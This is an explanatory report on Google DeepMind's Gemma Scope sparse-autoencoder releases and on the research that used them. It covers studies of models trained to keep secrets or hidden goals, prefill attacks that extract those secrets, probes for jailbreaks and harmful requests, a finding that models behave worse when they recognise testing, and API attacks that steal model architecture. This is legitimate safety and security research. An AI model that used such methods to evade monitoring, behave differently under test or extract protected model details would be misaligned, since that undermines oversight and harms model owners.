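One stated reason serves Google more directly. In its 2024 announcement, Google DeepMind said it hoped to make Gemma 2 "the best model family for open mechanistic interpretability research". Shah and colleagues similarly hoped it would become the "go-to" choice for academics and other outside researchers. Gemma 2 competes for this role with other open-weight families, such as Alibaba's Qwen.

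The announcement doesn't explain what Google would gain if researchers settled on Gemma, but several benefits are easy to infer. The most direct is free research on Google's own models. When an academic group uses Gemma to study why models hallucinate or how jailbreaks work, Google can apply the results to Gemma without first checking whether they carry over from someone else's model. Some of the results may also apply to Gemini, because the two families share technology.

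Popularity with researchers also tends to reinforce itself, because each study of Gemma gives the next group results to compare with and code to reuse, which makes a rival model less convenient. Teaching has a similar effect, since people who learn the subject on Gemma are likely to keep using it, and some may later apply for jobs at Google DeepMind. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* mentions that ARENA, a training programme for people entering AI safety research, would replace the first suite with the second in its course material.

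The interpretability team has a more immediate use for good public tools, because its members mentor many researchers who don't work for Google. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) count more than 70 pieces of outside work that the wider safety team had advised on in two years. Such projects are much easier to supervise on a model that everyone involved can download.

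The launch also had a commercial side. On the day of the 2024 announcement, Google published *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent* (Nanda, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), a post for software developers. The post, which had a product manager among its four authors, introduced Gemma Scope alongside two other additions to the Gemma range, the new 2B model and a set of content filters called ShieldGemma. In it, Google told developers that these releases would help them "create safer customer experiences", and suggested running the 2B model on its paid cloud services, among other places.

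In that setting, Gemma Scope was one more reason to choose Gemma. Nanda and colleagues also wrote that "open access, transparency, and collaboration are essential" for safe AI, but their post covers only Gemma and doesn't discuss how the principle applies to Gemini. It also doesn't estimate what Google stood to earn from wider use of Gemma, so the size of the commercial motive is unknown.

### What changed between 2024 and 2025

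The technical paper for the second suite includes a new list of open problems, which Google DeepMind says reflects how the team's views on SAEs, and on interpretability more broadly, had changed over the previous year.

| Subject of the questions | Number in 2024 | Number in 2025 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| How SAEs behave | 5 | 4 | New questions about whether Matryoshka training and multi-layer tools help |
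| Practical uses | 4 | 7 | Hallucinations, unfaithful reasoning, hidden goals and misleading correlations join jailbreaks and steering |
| Faults in SAEs | 5 | 4 | A question about tests against simpler methods appears, and the one about "true" concepts disappears |
| Circuits | 3 | 3 | The question about how Gemma does addition now includes a comparison with Anthropic's findings |
| Older questions about models | 5 | 4 | New questions about the traces that fine-tuning leaves and about unfaithful chain of thought |
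| Better SAE designs | 3 | 0 | The whole group disappears |

The biggest growth is in practical uses. One new item is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts behaving badly in unrelated situations. Another is the auditing game, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden goal and a second group tries to discover it. These games give SAEs a clear test, because the first group knows the right answer.

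In 2024 the team wanted outsiders to study how SAEs could capture features that don't fit the usual assumption of one direction per concept, and how much the SAEs could be compressed. But in 2025 it wrote that it was "less excited about fundamental research into new SAE architectures".

The 2024 list of design questions included how SAEs could deal efficiently with features spread across several layers. The second suite at least partly addresses this with crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders. Google DeepMind says it trained the suite in response to a "surge" of work using SAEs to trace circuits and explain complex behaviour, and it singles out Anthropic's work with cross-layer transcoders. The 2025 suite supplied tools to researchers who were already doing the kind of work the team had hoped to start in 2024.

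The second suite also puts more emphasis on chat models. In 2024, Google DeepMind had some evidence that separate SAEs for chat models weren't very important. The team had the chat version of Gemma 2 9B answer 1,024 prompts and measured the SAEs' delta loss on the answers. Delta loss was almost as low for SAEs trained on the base model as for those trained on the chat model.

But the base model's SAEs did less well on squared error. The team guessed that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly a model uses its existing features, and adds a few chat-specific ones that have little effect on predicting the next word. Such a feature could still matter a great deal for safety, for instance if it affected whether the model refuses a request. When Google DeepMind announced the second suite, it cited refusals, jailbreaks and the faithfulness of chain of thought as reasons for including tools for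 chat models.

In its 2025 announcement, which was at least as ambitious as the first, Google DeepMind hoped that researchers would use the suite to audit AI agents and develop protections against jailbreaks, hallucinations and sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It argued that tools for models of up to 27 billion parameters were essential because some behaviour appears only in larger models. Its example was C2S Scale, a 27-billion-parameter model that had helped discover a possible route to a cancer therapy. The example is weak, since DeepMind said in the same announcement that it hadn't trained Gemma Scope 2 on that model.

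The announcement also doesn't mention that the team had deprioritised SAE research. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, which was written for other researchers, mentions this and adds that the team hoped the suite would still "serve as a useful tool for the community". Shah and Farquhar later said the team changed its priorities because it had tried SAEs on a variety of practical tasks and got mostly negative results.

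Someone who read only the announcement would therefore overestimate how much Google DeepMind relied on these tools. The two positions are compatible, though, because a team can stop trying to invent better SAEs and still think that existing ones are worth having, particularly for circuit analysis, which the 2025 paper continues to recommend. The announcement also credits the first suite with enabling outside research on hallucination, on information that a model contains but doesn't reveal, and on training safer models.

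A more cynical explanation, that Google DeepMind gave away a method it no longer valued, might help explain why the company was comfortable with the second release, but it doesn't fit the first. In 2024, Shah and colleagues wrote that the team had "focused deeply" on SAEs, and it still released hundreds of them.

### What DeepMind lets its researchers publish

On 1 April 2025, between the two releases, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who said the restrictions were meant to protect the company's edge in AI. Investing.com's *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) summarises the new rules as a six-month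 embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals.

ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that some papers never came out, including ones with sensitive information about Gemini. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that, by the researchers' account, the company held back work showing weaker performance by Google's models and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's. In ITdaily's paraphrase, Google DeepMind replied that it still shared a lot of research with academics but acknowledged that its policy had changed.

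Nicholas Carlini, who studies attacks on machine learning systems, had already made a similar complaint under his own name when explaining why he left Google DeepMind for Anthropic that March. He wrote in *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025) that getting papers approved had become "considerably more difficult" over several years, and that he had managed to publish only by forcing his way through the approval process. His complaint was about security and privacy research, so it doesn't show how the company treated interpretability.

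Carlini thinks research on security and on flaws in machine learning should be open by default, because no single organisation can solve these problems alone. He accepts that companies will keep their methods for training the best models to themselves. Gemma Scope falls mostly on the open side of that line, since its purpose is to help people understand models. (Whether it could also help someone build a better model is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

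The stricter rules evidently didn't prevent the second release, which came eight months after the newspaper report. They also didn't stop the safety team from writing about Gemini. Shah and Farquhar list a paper on the probes that help detect misuse of Gemini, and another reporting that models may behave worse when they recognise that they are being tested. The team noticed this behaviour in Gemini itself, so Google DeepMind does sometimes publish unflattering findings about its flagship model.

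Even so, DeepMind publishes selectively. The probe paper contains only "some of our learnings", and Shah and Farquhar say that most of the team's work on developing safeguards against severe risks remains unpublished. They don't say why. The reason may be commercial secrecy, but a company might also withhold details of a safeguard to avoid helping people get around it.

### Was protecting Gemini a reason?

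Google DeepMind's announcements and technical papers for the two suites don't give protecting Gemini as a reason for using Gemma, and neither do the 2024 and 2026 summaries of the safety team's work. Attributing that motive to the company is therefore an inference.

DeepMind's stated reasons are enough to explain why it chose Gemma. It wanted to give outsiders tools they could use, and an SAE is of little use to someone who can't obtain the model's activations.

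However, this explanation takes for granted that Gemini is closed. Outsiders can't obtain Gemini's activations because Google has chosen not to release its weights or provide the activations through its API. Confidentiality may therefore have shaped the project even if no one on the interpretability team considered it. Once Google had decided to release Gemma's weights but not Gemini's, Gemma was the obvious choice for a public set of tools.

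The reports about publication policy make it more plausible that a suite of SAEs for Gemini would have met resistance. If reviewers blocked papers for containing sensitive information about Gemini, they would probably have scrutinized a release that described its activations layer by layer. But this evidence is indirect. The press accounts concern research papers, rely mostly on unnamed scientists, and don't mention any proposal for such a release.

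## Have the tools proved useful for safety research?

Researchers have used both suites to learn things about Gemma that matter for safety. But when they compared SAEs with simpler methods, the simpler methods usually worked at least as well. Results like these led Google DeepMind's interpretability team to lower the priority of SAE research by March 2025, nine months before it released the second suite.

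### Names a model doesn't recognise

Google DeepMind said in its 2025 announcement that the first suite had enabled research on hallucination. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) investigated why a model sometimes invents facts about an unfamiliar name and sometimes declines to answer.

They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and asked Gemma 2 2B and 9B for facts about each one. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then searched the Gemma Scope SAEs for latents that were active on one group and not the other. A latent's score for detecting unknown names was the share of unknown names that activated it minus the share of known names that did. A latent active on 80% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.75.

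The best latents worked for all four categories. In Gemma 2 2B, one was active on "Michael Jordan" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another on the misspelt "Michael Joordan" and the nonexistent "Turquoise Submarine".

To see whether these latents affect what the model says, the researchers steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B:

x_new = x + αd

Here x is the residual stream activation, d is the latent's direction in the SAE's dictionary, and α sets the strength. On 100 questions about unknown names, adding the "unknown" direction made the model refuse almost every time. Altering the model's weights so that no part of it could write in that direction made refusals much rarer.

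Steering could also produce the wrong behaviour. The unmodified model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist, but adding the "known" direction made it invent an answer. Adding the "unknown" direction made it refuse to answer a question about a famous player.

These SAEs were trained on the base model, which had not been trained to decline questions. Their directions still controlled refusals in the chat model, which suggests that fine-tuning used an existing mechanism. Ferrando and colleagues also traced part of that mechanism. Some attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, normally retrieve facts from the name. Adding the "unknown" direction made these heads attend less to the name.

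This is a real finding about how Gemma works, but it doesn't yet offer a way to fix hallucination, because the direction that stops the model inventing facts also stops it giving correct ones. The effects were also weaker in Gemma 2 9B and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers used labelled names to pick out the latents, so a linear probe or an ordinary steering vector made from the same names might have found a similar direction. The main steering experiments compare the latents with random ones, so they don't settle this.

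Another experiment looked for signs that the model was about to give a wrong answer. One latent, active on phrases such as "remains under investigation", separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.73, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. But the experiment used an SAE from outside Gemma Scope, because the first suite has none for the smallest chat model.

### Secrets a model keeps

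Google DeepMind also credits the first suite with helping researchers uncover information that a model has but doesn't reveal. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to keep secrets and then compared ways to extract the secrets.

The researchers based two of their three kinds of model on Gemma 2 9B so that they could use Gemma Scope. One kind gave hints about a word, such as "gold", without saying it. The other answered questions as if it knew the user's gender, while denying that it knew. They based the third kind on Llama 3.3 70B and trained it to follow an encoded instruction without revealing it.

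A small language model acted as the auditor. It saw one exchange with the secret-keeping model, plus whatever a particular technique had turned up, and had to guess the secret. For the SAE technique, the researchers had to decide which active latents to show it, so they gave each latent a score:

score = average strength × log(1 / share of ordinary tokens that activate it)

The second part favours rare latents, which usually carry more information. For example, a latent with an average strength of 10 that is active on a tenth of all tokens scores about 23, while one with an average strength of 5 that is active on one token in 10,000 scores about 46.

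In most settings, the auditor guessed correctly more often with information from the SAE latents than from the exchange alone. Latents from the original Gemma, which had no secret, gave no such benefit, so the improvement depended on the secret.

The most effective techniques worked without examining the model's internals. In a prefill attack, the researchers wrote the first words of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. When the auditor asked about the secret directly, these attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time on the gender and encoded-instruction models. The SAE technique also raised the auditor's success rate on those models, but by less. No technique worked well on the hidden-word model.

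Cywiński and colleagues attribute the SAEs' weaker showing to the fact that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so the secret may be missing from the activations the SAE analyzes. Prefill attacks, however, depend heavily on wording. The researchers tried ten openings on the gender model, and success rates ranged from 45% to 88%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

An earlier draft of the paper reported unrealistically good results for finding the hidden word with techniques that read activations. The researchers had fine-tuned the model only on conversations about its secret, which left artificial traces in its activations. They corrected this by adding ten times as much unrelated chat to the training data. Secrets may be even harder to find in real models, since a secret that emerges over long and varied training could be spread more widely through the activations.

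Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan of Google DeepMind co-wrote both this paper and the one on hallucination, and both projects went through MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety research. The two studies therefore show what researchers could do with Gemma Scope when its makers helped them. They are weaker evidence that it has been useful to researchers without that help.

### What fine-tuning changes

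*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (May 2026) is closer to the outside use that Google DeepMind hoped for. Its only author, Ruhaan Chopra, is an independent researcher who used Gemma Scope 2 to study what changes inside a model during fine-tuning.

Chopra fine-tuned four copies of the chat version of Gemma 3 1B, one each for logical inference, school mathematics, refusing harmful requests, and calling software tools. Most copies were trained on 2,000 examples. Chopra then compared activations before and after training using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

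The raw activations hardly seemed to change, with similarities of at least 0.96. But when Chopra passed them through an SAE, the resulting lists of latent strengths were much less similar. The similarity was lowest at layer 22 of the copy trained on logical inference, at 0.557 in the results table and 0.509 in the paper's introduction. Chopra concludes that fine-tuning changes the model's concepts a good deal even though the raw activations stay nearly the same.

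That conclusion is open to question, because an SAE's thresholds can turn a small change in an activation into a large change in its latents. In the worked example earlier, the activation (1.8, 2.4) switched on only latent C. If the first number rises to 2.1, the new activation still has a cosine similarity of 0.997 with the old one. But A's score now passes its threshold of 2, so A also switches on, and the similarity between the old and new latent strengths is only 0.83. Random changes of the same size might have a similar effect on Gemma's SAEs, but the study doesn't test this.

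Chopra also reports that safety training, unlike other fine-tuning, mainly affects early layers. The study identifies the main directions in which fine-tuning moved the activations, keeps those that switch an unusually large number of latents on or off, and counts the ten most affected latents for each. Safety training produced 30 such latents at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, whereas no other skill produced more at layer 7 than at layer 22. Since each direction contributes ten latents, the finding is based on three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22, in a single small model.

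The study does show that someone working alone can use the published tools to ask a detailed question about a chat model. Chopra didn't have to train any SAEs, and took the latents' descriptions from Neuronpedia.

### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of whether SAEs could compete on a task that developers need done. They tried to use activations to detect harmful requests, including requests with jailbreaks attached.

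They compared a linear probe, which can use all of the roughly 3,600 numbers in an activation of Gemma 2 9B, with probes that could use only one or a few SAE latents. They expected the SAE probes to do better on unfamiliar prompts, though not on prompts like those in the training data. They thought a probe restricted to a few latents would have to rely on the main concepts involved, such as danger or violence, while a linear probe might pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples.

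The team trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different sources, with two jailbreaks that hadn't appeared in training. The team also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as ones that quoted a dangerous request but only asked the model to find synonyms.

The linear probe was almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. The best single latent did worse. Probes with five or more latents came close to the linear probe and were nearly perfect on familiar kinds of prompt, but they lost more accuracy on unfamiliar ones than the linear probe did, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

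The team suspected that the first suite's SAEs for the chat model were poor at representing chat-specific concepts because they had been trained on ordinary documents, so it trained them further on the model's own replies. That improved the results but didn't close the gap. The SAEs' reconstruction errors caused some of the problem, since even a linear probe did slightly worse on the rebuilt activations than on the originals.

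SAEs did prove useful for checking the data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. The harmless set contained questions, while the harmful set contained only instructions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. The team removed this and similar differences before running the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too. The final scores therefore don't reflect the SAEs' contribution to cleaning the data.

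The test covers one concept in one model, and it doesn't reveal why the SAEs fell short. Gemma may represent harmful intent as a mixture of many concepts, in which case no single latent should match it. Or Gemma may have a clear concept that the SAE failed to learn. For a developer who wants to catch harmful requests, the practical lesson is the same either way: a linear probe is cheaper and works better. (Google now uses probes to help detect misuse of Gemini.)

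### A wider test with 113 tasks

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion a month earlier in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a headline ran on a front page. For each text, they recorded Gemma 2 9B's layer 20 activation at the last token.

The SAE probes used the 16 or 128 latents whose average strength differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples. The alternatives were five standard classifiers applied directly to the activations, including logistic regression, a common linear probe.

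With so many SAEs to choose from, some would beat the alternatives on the test data by luck. To guard against this, the researchers chose a method for each task as a practitioner would, by comparing all the methods on a separate set of examples and running only the best one on the test data. They did this with and without SAE probes among the options. With plenty of data, an SAE probe was chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average score.

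The researchers then made the tasks harder because they thought SAEs would help most when data was poor. They cut the number of training examples to as few as two, made one answer much more common than the other, and mislabeled up to half the training examples. SAE probes did not meaningfully improve results in any of these conditions.

They also tried eight tasks in which the test texts differed from the training texts, and ordinary logistic regression often did better on those too. In one failure, a latent that seemed to detect the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the phrase into French. It wasn't active on the French phrase at all. A safety team relying on a latent like this could miss a harmful request because the user wrote it in another language.

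Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on a biology-related task. Kantamneni and colleagues think a weak comparison may explain the difference. In Anthropic's test, the SAE probe could use a latent's highest strength anywhere in the text, not just at the last token. When they allowed this in their own tests, SAE probes won 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2%. The figure fell to 8.7% when the competing methods included a probe that could also draw on the whole text.

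An SAE latent that was active on ungrammatical text also led the researchers to suspect that many labels in a well-known collection of grammar examples were wrong. The majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels. Logistic regression could find the same kinds of mistake, although the SAE latent was more accurate on the mislabelled sentences.

Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs, including Matryoshka SAEs, on Gemma 2 2B. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. Neither this study nor Google DeepMind's tested the SAEs in Gemma Scope 2, which came later and might do somewhat better. Kantamneni and colleagues add that probing is only a stand-in for general usefulness, and that even a perfect set of concepts might give a probe only a small advantage.

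### Do SAEs find the true features?

An SAE can perform worse than a linear probe and still describe a model's concepts correctly. It is hard to check the description directly, because no one has a list of the features in a real model.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on artificial data made from features they had chosen themselves. Three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of those features. Yet the SAEs explained about 71% of the variance in the data, about as much as the standard and Matryoshka SAEs did in the earlier tests on Gemma 2 2B.

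So an SAE can reconstruct data fairly well without finding most of the features behind it. The "red triangle" latent described earlier is a simple example.

The 7–9% figure doesn't apply to Gemma, because the features of a real model may be easier or harder to recover than artificial ones. For real activations, the researchers built SAEs in which either the directions or the pattern of active latents had to stay random, and compared these with fully trained SAEs.

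| Test | Partly random SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability of latents | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Probing with a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing the model's behaviour | 0.73 | 0.72 |

If a partly random SAE scores almost as well as a trained one, a high score is poor evidence that training found anything real. Google DeepMind had already seen a milder version of this problem when it ran its automated interpretability test on an untrained SAE.

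Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current tests can't confirm that an SAE has learned meaningful features. SAEs may still learn such features, since the fault could lie mostly in the tests. The directions that Ferrando and colleagues found also had specific effects on refusals. But anyone who chooses a Gemma Scope latent for its convincing description should check that it does what the description suggests.

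### The dispute over what the failures mean

The harmful-intent test was one of several reasons Google DeepMind's team lowered its priority for SAEs. Smith and colleagues write that the test was disheartening but wouldn't have been enough by itself to change direction. Other groups had published negative results on using SAEs for probing, for steering, and for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. The known flaws of SAEs, including absorption and missing features, were also adding up. The few clear successes mostly involved narrow or contrived tasks.

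The team reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where they beat simpler methods. It concluded that SAEs and related tools, including transcoders and crosscoders, were "not likely to be a gamechanger any time soon". It also suspected that the field had put too much effort into them. The team planned to spend more time on other subjects, such as comparing versions of a model and studying models that others had trained to deceive.

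The team still expected SAEs to be useful in some situations, especially for investigating strange, unexplained behaviour. It encouraged work on the basic flaws of SAEs and praised Matryoshka SAEs as progress on two of them.

Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher who later helped supervise the study of secret-keeping models, objected to the choice of test in the discussion under the post. He argued that the experiment tested whether a classifier generalises better when it depends on only a few sensible concepts, rather than how well SAEs describe a model. Even a perfect SAE, he argued, might not produce probes that generalise better than ordinary ones.

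Another commenter pointed out that the comparison favours linear probes. An SAE's reconstruction loses information, so its latents contain less than the activations do. A linear probe is also trained on labels that define exactly what it should find. Gemma might represent harm slightly differently from how the test data defines it, and an SAE that captured Gemma's version would score lower as a result. The commenter suggested testing whether SAEs can predict the model's behaviour, such as refusing a request, instead of whether they agree with human labels.

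A member of the team replied that the size of the gap still mattered, because a slightly worse score would have been acceptable but a large gap suggested that the SAE hadn't found the right concepts. The same person thought SAEs were most useful for discovery and generating hypotheses, when researchers don't yet know what to look for. Once researchers have a concept in mind and can collect examples of it, they can train a probe.

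The evidence fits this division of labour fairly well, because SAEs revealed question marks in the harmful-intent data and wrong labels in the grammar data. But it doesn't show that SAEs are the best tool for discovery. Simpler methods could have found many of the same data problems, and prefill attacks were better at extracting secrets.

Marks estimates that only about 35% of the value of interpretability lies in finding problems that no one anticipated. He thinks more of it lies in cases where researchers know what worries them but can't collect examples that isolate it. For instance, a model might give the answer it believes, or the answer it expects the user to believe. When the two answers are the same, researchers can't tell from the answer which process produced it. If the two processes used different latents, researchers could tell them apart by checking which latents were active.

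Marks's own example of this approach was a classifier that guesses people's professions from short biographies and relies too much on gender. He and his colleagues removed gender-related latents without needing labelled examples of gender. Someone later found that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well, and Marks accepts that this makes the example less impressive. Another participant doubted that such cases would arise often, since a team willing to work hard on interpretability could put the same effort into collecting better data.

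### Interpretability without a trained dictionary

Cywiński and colleagues also used the logit lens, a method that needs no SAE. It applies the model's own output stage to an activation from a middle layer to show which words the model would predict from it. Like the SAE technique, it helped the auditor guess secrets, and it works on any downloadable model without extra training.

A more ambitious proposal is to return to neurons, which researchers had largely given up on because of polysemanticity. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, published by the interpretability company Goodfire in November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues studied the MLP neurons of the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

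Some researchers argue that neurons are easier to interpret than previously assumed, partly because a neuron affects the rest of the model mostly when it is strongly active. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations each time the model ran, its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They then traced what caused each neuron's strong activations and how later parts of the model used them. Most neurons had a single role, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Some were still polysemantic, meaning they responded to several unrelated concepts.

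AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a short description of each. Using a description alone, a language model could tell a passage that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers also switched a neuron off and replaced its activity with values predicted from the description, which repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.

These are strong results, but random text is a fairly easy comparison, and the descriptions work best when a neuron is highly active. The tests also measure how well people can describe neurons, and SAE latents have often done well on such tests without being useful for much else. To show that neurons are a better tool for safety, researchers would need to test them in comparisons like the one on harmful intent. MLP neurons cover only part of a model, whereas Gemma Scope includes SAEs for the attention output and the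 residual stream.

If the approach holds up, it would weaken two of the main arguments for a suite like Gemma Scope: that it saves researchers the cost of training their own dictionaries, and that it gives them a shared reference. Neurons come with the model, and each has the same number in every copy. Researchers could also study Gemma 4 this way without waiting for Google DeepMind to release official tools. They would still benefit from sharing descriptions of neurons, which take a lot of computing to produce, and Goodfire has published an atlas of the neurons it studied.

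Outsiders still couldn't study Gemini this way.

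## What would the same tools have disclosed if built on Gemini?

If Google had trained SAEs on Gemini and published them, no one outside the company could have used them as intended. An SAE's encoder takes the model's activations as input, and outsiders can't obtain Gemini's activations.

Gemma's activations would not substitute for Gemini's, because the two may differ in length and the models probably use different directions for the same concept.

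Outsiders also couldn't work out Gemini's directions from its answers, for a reason Khilar (2026) explains in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*. Suppose a model's final activation is (1, 0), and it scores the word "cat" by multiplying this by (2, 0), which gives 2. If we rotate both lists a quarter turn, to (0, 1) and (0, 2), the score is still 2. A model rotated this way answers every prompt as the original does, so its answers can't show which way its directions point.

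Even so, people can learn something from an SAE's files without running it.

### What the shape of the files would reveal

An outsider could work out Gemma 2 9B's width and depth from its SAEs. In a residual stream SAE, each latent's direction contains as many numbers as the activation does. This model's decoder directions are 3,584 numbers long, so its width is 3,584. The first suite has SAEs for 42 layers, so the model's depth is 42. The Gemma Team's technical report, *Gemma 2* (2024), confirms both figures.

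A rule of thumb converts width and depth into an approximate number of parameters:

parameters ≈ 12 × depth × width²

12 × 42 × 3,584² ≈ 6.5 billion

The 12 in the rule comes from the original transformer design. In each layer, attention uses four tables of width × width numbers, and the MLP uses two tables that are each four times as large, for a total of 12 × width² numbers. The rule leaves out the embedding table, which turns tokens into lists of numbers. Without embeddings, Gemma 2 9B has about 8.3 billion parameters, so the rule's estimate is 22% too low.

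The estimate is too low because Gemma's MLPs have three weight matrices instead of two. The MLPs account for 6.5 billion parameters, and attention adds about 1.85 billion.

An outsider could correct part of this error using the attention SAEs. Google DeepMind trained these on the combined output of the attention heads, before the model converts it back to the residual stream's width. In the 9B model, that output is 4,096 numbers long, which reveals the size of one attention table and, in a standard design, a second. An outsider couldn't work out the inner width of the MLPs from the files, because researchers choose a transcoder's number of latents.

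Width and depth would reveal much less about the size of a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many MLPs, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Suppose a version of Gemma 2 9B had eight experts in every layer, each as large as the current model's MLP, and used two for each token. It would have about 54 billion parameters outside the embeddings and use about 15 billion of them for each token. Its width and depth would be unchanged, so the rule would still give 6.5 billion.

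### What outsiders can learn without the files

In March 2024, four months before the first Gemma Scope release, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that they could find a model's width through its API. They used the model's last step, which multiplies the final activation by a large table to score every token in its vocabulary. Carlini was still at Google DeepMind then, and his co-author Arthur Conmy also worked on Gemma Scope.

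Suppose that, for each prompt, a model computes scores for 50,000 tokens from an activation of 2,048 numbers. Once an attacker has collected the scores for 2,048 sufficiently varied prompts, the scores for any new prompt will be a combination of those already collected. The attacker can find the activation's width by counting the prompts needed to reach that point. On Pythia 1.4B, an open-weight model with a width of 2,048, the method gave 2,047.

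Commercial APIs didn't provide all the scores. OpenAI's API returned log probabilities for only the five likeliest tokens, but it let users add a bonus to any token's score. Suppose the likeliest next token is "Paris" and an attacker wants the score for "banana". The attacker adds 20 to the score for "banana", which then appears in the top five with a log probability 1 higher than that of "Paris". Without the bonus, "banana" must score 19 lower than "Paris". Repeating this for the whole vocabulary reveals all the scores relative to one another.

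With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tried the attack on five of its models. They found the widths of two older ones, ada (1,024) and babbage (2,048), for $1 and $2. For $4 and $12, they recovered the whole final table of each, apart from an ambiguity like the rotation described above. They also found the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, for $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed those two widths and asked the researchers not to publish them.

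That month, however, *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) used the same weakness to estimate GPT-3.5 Turbo's width at about 4,096, at a cost of under $1,000.

OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. According to *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by July 2026 most commercial providers gave the log probability of only the token the model produced and no longer let users adjust scores.

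Ellis and colleagues worked around these limits. They wrote prompts with emoji and mixed scripts that spread a model's probability over many possible next tokens, then ran each prompt up to a million times to sample many different tokens. They kept only the tokens that had appeared for every prompt in a large group, which gave them a complete table of log probabilities from which to estimate the model's width. Across 32 open-weight models, the estimates were off by 23% on average and exactly right for four.

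The researchers estimated depth by measuring how long a model took to start answering very long prompts. This time grows roughly in proportion to depth × width × the square of the prompt's length. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, the estimates of depth and total size were off by about 53% on average, even when the researchers supplied the correct width.

The attack typically needed about 400 billion tokens per model. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, that would cost $400,000. The researchers didn't try the attack on a commercial API, and their largest model had 30 billion parameters, so no one knows how well the attack would work on Gemini.

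A model's total size also affects how much it remembers, which an outsider can test by asking it questions. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tests models on obscure facts that they can't work out by reasoning, with scores calibrated on 93 open-weight models. It puts Gemini 2.5 Pro at about 3 trillion parameters, though the true figure could easily be three times higher or lower. For mixture-of-experts models, the scores followed total parameters more closely than the number used for each token, so the method can detect parameters that the width-and-depth rule misses.

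The estimates can also be badly wrong. The method put Claude Opus 4.5 at about 892 billion parameters and the later Opus 4.8 at about 236 billion. Li attributes the drop to the newer model refusing more questions, not to a smaller size.

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) instead tested how well models could continue fragments of famous texts such as *Alice in Wonderland*. This gave minimum sizes of 405 billion parameters for a preview of Gemini 3 Flash and 104 billion for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The true sizes may be much larger, since the same method gave a minimum of 111 billion for an open-weight mixture-of-experts model that has 1 trillion. Nikolić left out Gemini Pro because its reasoning would distort the test and users can't turn it off.

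SAEs for every layer of Gemini would have replaced these rough estimates of width and depth with exact figures. If Gemini is a mixture-of-experts model, outsiders would have learned much less from them about its total size.

### What the contents could reveal

The numbers inside the files, and the descriptions published with them, could disclose more than the shapes. The table rates each possible disclosure as "demonstrated" if the Gemma releases already contain the equivalent information, "plausible" if there is a clear route to the information but no one has shown that it works, and "speculative" if several steps are unproven. These ratings are judgements, because no one has published such files for Gemini.

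| Possible disclosure | Where an outsider would find it | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Width and depth | Shapes and number of the files | Demonstrated |
| Roughly what each MLP computes | Transcoders | Demonstrated |
| Passages from the training data | Example texts shown for each latent | Plausible, but avoidable |
| Subjects covered in training | Labels of latents | Plausible |
| What post-training changed | Differences between base and chat SAEs | Plausible |
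| Ways around safeguards | Labels and examples for latents linked to refusal or monitoring | Speculative |

Transcoders would disclose the most about the model itself, because a set covering every layer amounts to an approximate copy of all the MLPs. In Gemma 2 9B, the MLPs hold 78% of the parameters outside the embeddings. But the copy's errors would probably build up from layer to layer, and a rival couldn't run the model without Gemini's attention weights and embedding tables, which transcoders don't include.

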